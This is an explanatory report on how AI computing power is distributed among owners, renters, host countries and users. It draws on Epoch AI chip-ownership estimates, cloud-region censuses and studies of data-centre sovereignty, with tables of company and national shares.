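# Who Holds Computing Power, and How Unequal Access to It Shapes the Benefits and Risks of Advanced AI

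## What computing power is and what it means to hold it

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of computer chips to carry out arithmetic. Developers use a very large amount of it to create an AI model, and the model uses more each time someone runs it. A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, other companies rent them, governments decide where manufacturers may ship them, and most people who use AI products never see the hardware. Compute inequality is the difference in how much compute these actors can direct.

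### AI chips and the unit for counting them

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and both making and running the model come down to multiplying and adding those numbers. An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of these calculations at once. Engineers rate its speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. The best-known AI chip is the H100, which the American firm Nvidia launched in 2022 for about $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. A chip of this class draws around 1,000 watts at full load, roughly as much as a running microwave oven. Frontier developers, the companies training models at or near the highest current capability, link tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres.

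Chips vary so much in speed that a simple count misleads. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers used in a calculation. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, and large developers now commonly use 8-bit precision. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

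H100e is based on chips' specifications on paper, so it doesn't account for the time real chips spend idle, waiting for data from memory or neighbouring chips. The gap between specified and actual performance can be large. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) grew 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Two companies with equal H100e may therefore differ considerably in what they can do. The sales totals are also estimates, and most of their 90 percent confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

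### What the chips do all day

A developer uses compute for research and training, for serving customers, and for its own purposes. Training adjusts a model's parameters using large amounts of data until the model performs well, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Inference is running the finished model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company with more chips can try more ideas, as well as train bigger models.

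Inference that a holder runs for its own purposes is harder to see from outside, because no customer pays for it. Meta runs large models to choose which posts and advertisements its users see. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents in their own work, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series found in October 2026 that this usage, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A company that keeps its chips for its own use gets all of the work its model does, instead of sharing it with customers.

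More training compute has tended to produce more capable models. It lets a developer train a larger model on more data, and performance on broad tests has risen fairly predictably as a result. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. In the simplest version, each multiplication of compute by the same factor improves capability by a similar amount, so each further improvement takes many times more compute than the last. Developers have nonetheless increased the training compute of frontier language models five-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard.

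Raw compute is only part of this, since methods and data improve too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual way of putting the two together:

effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method needs only a third of the operations to match the old method's performance, the efficiency gain is threefold, and 10²⁵ operations with the new method achieve as much as 3 × 10²⁵ with the old one. The yearly gain is very uncertain. Published estimates for the main phase of training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, and the essay's best guess for training as a whole is about tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

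The gain from a better method may also depend on how much computing power its user has. In small training experiments that Epoch AI discusses, switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continues at the scale of real models, the same published idea is more useful to whoever has more chips. Real models are many orders of magnitude larger than these experiments, however, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the pattern is far from certain to hold.

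Compute also determines how many copies of a finished model can work at once. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* roughly estimated this number for autumn 2025. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for inference, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. Its GPT-5 model needed perhaps 100 to 600 billion operations per token (a word or part of one). Combined with usage statistics, these figures gave about 19 trillion tokens a day.

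Expressing OpenAI's output as a number of human workers is difficult because it depends on how many tokens equal a day's work. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. On software tasks, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what takes a person a working day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods produced a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do at the time, so it measures capacity and does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

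### One chip, five holders

Having compute can mean owning chips, renting them, hosting them on one's territory, regulating their sale, or using them. Different parties often do each of these. One example is an Nvidia chip bound for Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi.

The chip's owner will probably be G42, a state-backed Emirati technology firm, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* entry. An owner can lease the chip out, sell it, or choose a new tenant when a lease ends. OpenAI is the closest to a renter. When the partners announced the project in 2025, they planned for G42 to build the site and for OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle to operate it, as Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026* reported. While such an arrangement lasts, the operator decides which model the chip runs.

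As the host, the United Arab Emirates supplies the land and electricity, and its law applies on the site. Hosting brings risk as well as control. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) reports that strikes hit two of Amazon's cloud facilities in the country in March 2026, and that in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there.

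American rules required government approval for every sale of advanced chips to the Emirates, and approvals came slowly. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* dates the authorisation of 35,000 Nvidia processors for G42 to November 2025, months after the two governments announced a deal. The approval depended on security assurances, and the first chips arrived only in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official as first AI chips* (2026). A rule of July 2026 then let G42 buy without a licence until 6 April 2027, unless the US Bureau of Industry and Security decides otherwise. After that date, G42 must either have become an American company, a condition that EnterpriseAM notes the rule leaves undefined, or go back to the Bureau, so it may be unable to replace chips it owns outright.

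The last of the five is the user, the person or body whose tasks the chip runs. The New Arab reported at the launch that the partners had Emirati government agencies in mind. Such an agency gets the completed work, which is the purpose of the arrangement, but it has the weakest hold of the five because it can only request answers while the service lasts and has no say over the machine.

A chip in the United Arab Emirates with an Emirati owner and an American renter counts as Emirati in a table of owners or territories, but as American in a table of renters. The distinction between owning and renting also matters outside the Gulf. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, while five American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's stock.

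### Why nobody can copy a chip

The other ingredients of AI are much harder to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, and finds compute unusually easy to govern. Anyone can download a published algorithm and share it almost for free, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

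Chips are physical objects with known specifications, so an inspector can count them. Whoever possesses a chip can shut others out, for example by unplugging the network cable, and can remove a hacker after noticing the intrusion. A chip can perform only so many operations per second, so the capacity one party is using is not available to another at the same time. Economists call this rivalry.

Supply is concentrated too. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. This concentration is a large part of why a government can have some control over chips that it neither owns nor hosts.

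Control over computing power is still imperfect. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, and an observer who finds one still does not know which models run there. Sastry and colleagues also note that some specialised systems do impressive things with little compute, so a shortage of chips does not rule out every dangerous or valuable use. Still, because compute is rivalrous, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, do not give everyone the same capacity to use them. A university can download the same model as a large company for free without gaining the chips to run a million copies.

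### The claim under test

The claim is that the effects of compute depend on who holds it as well as on how much exists. If the same total were distributed differently, the outcomes for income, safety and political power would differ.

Chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Split evenly among the world's population, 20 million would be one H100e for every 400 people. At the digital-worker calculation's ratio of about 15 workers per H100e, each person would get some 17 minutes of AI labour per working day. If one actor held the entire stock, it would have a workforce of about 290 million, compared with 2.1 million staff at the largest human employer. These estimates are as uncertain as the earlier ones, and no one is close to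 directing the whole stock. The number of operations is the same in both cases, but it is hard to believe that the two worlds would be alike.

An equal split would also prevent anyone from training a frontier model alone, because training one takes a great many chips with fast links between them and each person would have only a four-hundredth of an H100. People would have to pool their shares. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100e could run dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

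OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* describes an economic risk that AI could compound the advantages of the largest institutions if only they can afford the most capable agents. Spreading compute more widely could either improve or reduce safety. It would increase the number of actors who might do something reckless, but concentrating compute makes everyone depend on the care of a few. Concentration also raises a political problem, because an actor with a large enough AI workforce might need much less cooperation from other people.

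There is a serious case for doubting that it matters who owns computing power. If anyone can rent chips at the going price, compute should go to whoever values it most, and ownership would determine who collects the rent but not what the chips are used for. Ownership would then affect how compute is used only if the market fails in some way, such as when owners refuse certain customers, governments block sales, buyers can't afford important uses, or an early lead makes it easier to gain a larger one. Another difficulty is that the total amount of compute is not fixed. The compute in newly sold chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and a policy that changes who holds compute may well change that growth.

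Counts of chips and data centres can show how unequally computing power is held, but not the effects of that inequality. Studying the effects requires other kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness. Mathematical and economic models can show what a given distribution implies under stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true. Strategic arguments can address dangers that have no precedent, but provide little evidence of how likely they are. Controlled experiments can isolate cause and effect by giving otherwise similar parties different amounts of compute or access, though usually on a far smaller scale than that of companies and states.

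Observational studies compare real universities and firms, but it is hard to isolate the effect of compute because those with more of it also tend to have more money and better-known staff. A case report can show that something happened and how, but not how often it happens. Expert surveys, scenarios and strategy games record what informed people expect in situations that have not yet arisen, and those people may be wrong.

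## Counts of AI chips by company: owners, renters and users

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have bought, so outsiders estimate the number from sales, electricity use and spending. Epoch AI has used this kind of evidence to count chips in two ways, by the company that owns them and by the developer that uses them. Five American technology companies own most of the chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest users among AI developers, rent nearly all the chips they use.

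### Owners

To count who owns AI chips, Epoch AI first estimates how many were sold by dividing chip designers' reported revenue by the average price of a chip. It then allocates these chips among buyers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, all the chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves are assigned to those two companies, and all of Huawei's to Chinese customers.

Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's stock, and their owners are harder to identify. Nvidia has told investors several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and outside analysts have estimated each customer's share. The research firm Omdia put Microsoft's purchases in 2024 at 485,000 chips and Meta's at 224,000. Epoch AI's researchers check such figures against each company's total capital spending. If Meta had still accounted for 11 percent of Nvidia's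 data-centre revenue in 2025, it would have spent a smaller share of its capital budget on Nvidia products than before, which is implausible given how quickly it was expanding its AI data centres. The researchers therefore raised their estimate of Meta's share to about 13 percent.

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, rounded, are as follows.

| Owner | H100e owned | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
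| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12.5% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11.5% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | just under 6 million | 29% |

Google leads because of its own chips, the TPUs, which provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the combined share of the five hyperscalers, which are very large cloud and data-centre companies, rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. That rise may not have continued, because Nvidia's sales to its other customers grew faster than its sales to the hyperscalers in the quarter ending in January 2026.

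Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the five companies' share was lower, at about two-thirds. Most of the difference probably comes from a double count. Until 15 April, Epoch AI did not subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which made the world total about a million H100e too large, according to its *Changelog* (2026). If the five held 14.2 million H100e out of 21 million, their share was 68 percent, and removing the extra million raises it to 71 percent.

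A larger revision came in March 2026, when Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed sales volumes. Epoch tries to allow for such errors by running its model many times with different plausible inputs and reporting the range that contains 90 percent of the results. For Google's holdings, this range is 4.3 to 5.9 million H100e. Two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is fairly certain which company has more, because an error in the estimate of Nvidia's total sales would move both in the same direction.

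The shares also depend on the unit of measurement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it began selling around the end of 2024, supplied 50 percent of the world's 8-bit computing speed in mid-2026 but 73 percent of its capacity to run AI agents, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A company that relied mostly on other chips, as Google did, probably had a smaller share of the world's capacity to run agents than of its total H100e.

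Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index is 10,000 when one company has the whole market and approaches zero when many small companies share it. The five hyperscalers contribute about 1,230 points, more than half of them from Google. The other 29 percent adds almost nothing if it belongs to many small owners, and about 140 points if it belongs to owners as large as Oracle. The total is therefore between about 1,230 and 1,370, about the same as in a market of seven or eight equal owners and far below the 10,000 of a monopoly.

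### Users

OpenAI is the easiest developer to measure because it has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it rents. That power was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year contained the same mix of chips as Nvidia's recent sales. The mix matters because newer chips do more work per watt. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a megawatt can power about 690 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to match the computing power of 1,210 H100s. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew faster than its electrical power, about 17-fold in two years compared with about tenfold.

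A second method estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on rented computing in 2025. Dividing its rate of spending at the end of the year by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, compared with 1.74 million estimated from electrical power. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods have little in common. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from electrical power.

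The evidence for the other developers is weaker, as the table of Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 shows.

| Developer | H100e used (millions) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | a competitor's estimate of its power |
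| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | its known data centres |

The estimate for Anthropic is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI had a motive to understate its competitor's capacity, and the researchers widened the interval to allow for error. Spending data suggests an even lower figure, since Anthropic reportedly paid only 42 percent as much as OpenAI for computing in 2025, though the memo put its capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. That gap could also be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for each chip. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere, so a total above one million is plausible.

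DeepMind is the AI laboratory inside Google, and the main difficulty is separating the two. The researchers estimated that 69 percent of Google's chips were installed and running. Google's finance chief had said that about half of the company's AI computing served its cloud business, and the researchers guessed that DeepMind's models and research took 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the other. This gives DeepMind 46 percent overall:

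5.0 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

DeepMind's share of Google's running chips could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, so it is unclear whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more. The estimate for Meta's laboratory relies on a similar guess, that it had about half of what Meta was running. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest interval because its parent, SpaceX, has published details of its main data centres. Even so, the model run in Epoch AI's documentation gives it 0.64 million, slightly more than the figure in the launch table.

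OpenAI divided its compute evenly between research and customers in 2025, which left about 900,000 H100e for research and training, more than SpaceXAI had in total. In 2024, OpenAI had devoted a larger share to research. Anthropic still spent most of its computing budget on research and training in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the largest users of compute by renting it, which supports the view that ownership need not determine who can use it. However, they had few suppliers. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a younger company that specialises in AI computing), and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google, whose own laboratory competed directly with Anthropic.

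### The other half of the world's compute

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five developers had 38 percent of them. If chips take six months, only 12 million were running. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are based on chips sold, so they would fall too, and the five developers' share would be about 47 percent. Epoch AI also concludes that their share was probably under half.

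Much of the rest runs the recommendation systems of Meta and Google. Analysts estimated in mid-2025 that such systems used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's AI chips. Google rents many of its chips to outside customers. Smaller developers train their own language models, and cloud companies run open-weight models for anyone who pays. Image and video generation, biology and robotics also use chips. Nobody has published a full breakdown.

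Without that breakdown, the concentration index for users can only be bounded. Assuming 16 million H100e were running, the five developers contribute about 325 points. Even if all the rest belonged to users as large as OpenAI, the total would be only about 970, below the 1,230 or more for owners. Use was therefore less concentrated than ownership, provided that DeepMind counts as a separate user from the rest of Google. Counting them as one user, on the view that Google's management ultimately directs both, would give a higher figure.

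### Growth in 2026 and the projection of rising shares

Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's stock was growing 2.6-fold a year up to mid-2026. At that rate, the 20 million H100 equivalents in place at the end of 2025 would become about 52 million by the end of 2026. Growth was previously faster, averaging an estimated 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, published in January 2026.

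The slowdown may not last. Epoch AI notes that it may partly reflect a pause between generations of chips, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. In the next quarter, Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue was 110 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Shipments of Google's TPUs also doubled in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100e.

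Epoch AI's company tables go no later than December 2025, but spending gives some idea of how the largest renters' use of compute has changed since. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year. Some of Anthropic's money went to SpaceX, which leases it chips even though it competes with Anthropic through SpaceXAI.

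When rents rise, spending on rented chips grows faster than the number of chips, and rents rose sharply in 2026. Nvidia's finance chief said in November that some customers renewing leases on the company's older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. A company that spends four times as much may therefore get less than four times the computing power.

In May 2026 Epoch AI illustrated what would happen if the largest users kept growing faster than the world's stock. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their computing power every year while the stock triples. Each year their share is then multiplied by 4/3:

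share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share doubles to 40 percent after 2.4 years and reaches 84 percent after five. Its growth must slow at some point, because at this rate it would pass 100 percent after about 5.6 years. If the combined share of all five developers grew at the same rate from 38 percent, it would reach 100 percent in about three and a half years.

Other users might keep their chips. Long contracts already commit much of the world's cloud capacity, although a rich developer can sometimes buy out another customer's contract. If the largest developers acquire most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total stock. Quadrupling their compute every year would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

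Finance could become a constraint sooner. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, capital spending by the five hyperscalers was growing about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow 23 percent, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 if both trends continued. The companies can borrow or sell shares, and several have. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

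Chips also need buildings and electricity. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) reports from satellite images that American developers began work on 28 percent less data-centre capacity in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. October was then the second-biggest month on record, but nine states, which hold 41 percent of planned American capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause.

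The projection starts from a tentative estimate and extends two years of growth to five, so it is best read as an illustration of how quickly a modest difference in growth rates can concentrate compute.

### Control, unknown owners and idle chips

A count by owner assigns each chip to one company, although several parties may have some control over it. Outside investors own part of some data centres that Epoch AI credits to a technology company, and lenders may hold the chips as collateral. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI cannot redirect to research. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total, and including them might raise that total by up to a quarter. It does count the similar chips that serve Anthropic's models in other companies' clouds toward Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them. Executives at Google and Meta divide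 their companies' chips between research, products and customers, and neither company publishes the full breakdown.

The exact makeup of "Other" is also not publicly known. Specialised AI cloud companies are probably the largest group, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. CoreWeave alone has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, and there are dozens of smaller ones. Banks, manufacturers and other firms may buy chips to keep their data private, and national laboratories buy them for science. About 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to projects supported by governments outside the United States, but companies seem to own most of those chips, so these projects overlap with the cloud companies. The count does not show whether "Other" contains one large unknown owner or a thousand small ones, and one large owner would matter more for the distribution of power.

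A chip can also count as sold long before it is used. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and installation follows weeks or months later. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 systems for months after cloud companies had received them. Epoch AI's estimates allow for an average delay of six weeks to six months, but there is little direct evidence of how long it is. Even the count by user measures the chips available to each developer, not how much they are used, so an idle rented chip counts the same as one running all day.

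## Counts of AI data centres by country: location, ownership and chip supply

A government's law applies to the chips on its territory, whichever company owns them, so researchers have also counted AI data centres by country. Most countries have no AI data centres that outside customers can rent, and where these exist, an American or Chinese company usually runs them. The American lead is larger in computing power than in number of sites. The United States has about a fifth of the AI-equipped cloud sites in the best-known count but has received nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power since 2022.

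### The Oxford census of cloud regions

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map AI data centres worldwide. It covers public clouds, which rent computing to any paying customer. A cloud company groups its data centres into "regions", each a cluster of linked buildings near a named city, and customers choose the region where their work will run. In October 2023, the researchers used the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to list every region and record which of five Nvidia chips it offered.

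The count covered 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the AI chips surveyed. China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22, almost half in total. But the American regions had better chips. Eight of them offered the H100, then the best available, and the only other region that did was in the Netherlands. Chinese regions mostly offered the V100, a chip from 2017 that American export rules did not cover.

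Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries by the best chip on offer. The "Compute North" had the H100 or the 2020 A100, which are fast enough for training large models. Besides the United States and China, it included 15 places, of which only India was in the Global South. The 13 countries of the "Compute South" had only the V100, which may be too slow for training but can still run finished models. Every other country belonged to the "Compute Desert". A government in the Compute North could, in principle, require an audit before a developer trains a model on its soil. In the Compute South, it could at least decide which models run on local machines, while a government in the Compute Desert has no such machines to regulate.

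All the Latin American countries with AI chips (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru) were in the Compute South, as was South Africa, the only African country with AI chips. The categories follow national wealth only loosely. Norway, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were in the Compute Desert because their cloud regions had no AI chips. Taiwan, despite TSMC's factories, was in the Compute South, with a single cloud region that had V100 chips.

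The researchers interviewed ten experts about why the best chips were so concentrated. One explanation was that new chips reach American data centres first and spread later, in which case the gap should narrow. Another was that developers can send training work to a distant data centre with little downside, so cloud companies save money by building a few very large sites. Distance matters more when running a finished model, because a voice assistant, for example, becomes annoyingly slow if the server is too far away. This second explanation would explain why the V100 was spread more evenly than the newer chips, and it gives less reason to expect the gap in training chips to close.

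The same three researchers later repeated the census for nine cloud companies, including European ones such as OVHcloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. These regions, which press reports often call "AI hubs", were in 33 countries (earlier reports gave 32). The United States had 26, China 22 and the European Union 27. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suitable for training, and the other nine had chips suitable only for inference.

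In the second census, Brazil was the only South American country with a hub, and South Africa was still the only African one. Argentina, Chile and Peru no longer appeared, perhaps because cloud companies had retired their V100s or because the census had stopped counting such an old chip.

### Three levels of sovereignty

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, their paper on the second census, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three things that governments may mean by sovereignty over compute: AI compute on their territory, data centres owned by domestic companies, or chips from domestic suppliers.

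American companies run 87 of the 132 hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Companies from outside Europe must therefore run at least 21 of the European Union's 27 hubs. American companies run at least 61 hubs outside the United States. Chip supply is even more concentrated, since only the United States and China have domestic suppliers of AI chips, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*.

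Finland's position differs by location, ownership and chip supply. The 2023 census found one cloud region there, with no AI chips, so Finland was in the Compute Desert. But the census covered only commercial clouds, so it left out LUMI, a supercomputer in the Finnish town of Kajaani with 11,912 AI-capable chips. With LUMI included, Finland does quite well on location. LUMI belongs to a joint undertaking of European governments, so Finland shares control with its neighbours, and no American or Chinese cloud company decides who may use it. The chips come from AMD, an American company, and Finland would need American suppliers and the American government's consent to replace them with similar ones.

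China has cloud regions on its own territory, owned by its own companies, but in 2023 they relied heavily on Nvidia chips. The extent of that reliance cannot be determined from the census, because it recorded only Nvidia's chips and not Huawei's.

### What the "70 percent" and "90 percent" refer to

The nine cloud companies in the second census represent about 70 percent of the global market, a figure often quoted without its context. OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which uses the same method, makes clear that this is their share of spending on public clouds. Much of that money pays for storage and ordinary software, and none of it covers the clusters that companies build for their own use. The census therefore does not cover 70 percent of the world's AI compute.

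The second figure is that American and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of the hubs; they run 126 of the 132, or 95 percent. The consulting firm Deloitte turned this into 90 percent of "all AI compute" and used the remaining 10 percent as the starting point for a forecast. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* (2025) applied the figure to all specialised AI data centres. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) is the most careful, limiting the claim to data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Even that is a little too broad, because the census left out small national cloud companies, which would probably lower the American and Chinese share.

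Deloitte's version may still be roughly right, because the five hyperscalers alone own 71 percent of the world's AI compute and other American and Chinese companies own some of the rest. But this evidence comes from counting chips, which the census did not do.

In the census, a region with a few dozen chips and a region with a hundred thousand each count as one hub. Cloud companies keep their chip numbers confidential, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would or could disclose them. Capacity can differ greatly between sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, would not appear in the census because SpaceX is not one of the nine cloud companies it covers.

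### Counts by performance

Adding up computing speed accounts for differences in capacity between hubs, which a simple count ignores. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance in a dataset of large AI machines, and China 15 percent. Chinese operators publish little about their machines, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on such machines as lower bounds.

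Epoch AI published a newer estimate in October 2026 that does not depend on operators announcing their machines. It used customs records and domestic production data to work out where AI chips had gone since 2022. By computing power, 72 percent had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China made itself.

| Count | Unit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
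| Lehdonvirta and colleagues, 2023 data | AI-equipped cloud regions, by location | 22% | 27% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | AI-equipped cloud regions, by location | 20% | 17% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | AI-equipped cloud regions, by company's nationality | 66% | 30% |
| Pilz and colleagues | Performance of AI supercomputers, by location | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI | Computing power of chips supplied since 2022, by destination | 72% | about 10% |

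The American share is more than three times as large by computing power as by number of regions, because American sites have more and newer chips and the largest sites are often private clusters. China's share is smaller by computing power than by number of regions, for the opposite reason. China received 18 percent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 percent of their computing power, according to the Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

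Chinese companies' share in Epoch AI's count by owner was about half of China's share in the customs data. Smuggling may explain much of the difference, because a count by buyer assigns a smuggled chip to its first buyer.

The yearly figures give little sign that the gap between countries will close by itself. The United States received 60 to 63 percent of new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Its share should have fallen by now if chips were simply reaching the United States first and then spreading to other countries. The trend fits better with the view that large sites attract further investment, though export controls on China and spending by a few American companies would also raise the share.

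### Who operates data centres outside the United States

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) investigated who runs the chips in data centres outside the United States, which a count of chips by destination cannot show. In 2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool. Where it found nothing clear, they used ordinary searches and industry databases, and they checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects, worth about $360 billion, in 123 countries. Chip counts were public for only a few projects, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power.

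American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the investment. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the American share of investment was 56 percent. Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of all investment, including projects inside China, where many go unreported. Domestic companies in the other countries accounted for 11 percent. Chinese operators were most common in South Asia and parts of Africa, such as Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs.

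The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment, partly because many planned data centres had no announced operator. Excluding these projects raises the American share from 48 to about 75 percent. The sample may also over-represent large foreign companies, because the standard search question covered "partnerships with large companies" as well as national projects.

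Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. This gave a rough figure for how much capacity the American government could claim authority over, either because it is on American soil or because an American company operates it:

54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

The 54 percent covers large data centres in general. Replacing it with Epoch AI's 72 percent for AI chips, and using the 56 percent for AI projects, gives about 88 percent. This calculation mixes investment plans from 2024 with chips supplied up to 2026, but it suggests 76 percent may be too low for AI.

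### What a host can do with chips it does not own

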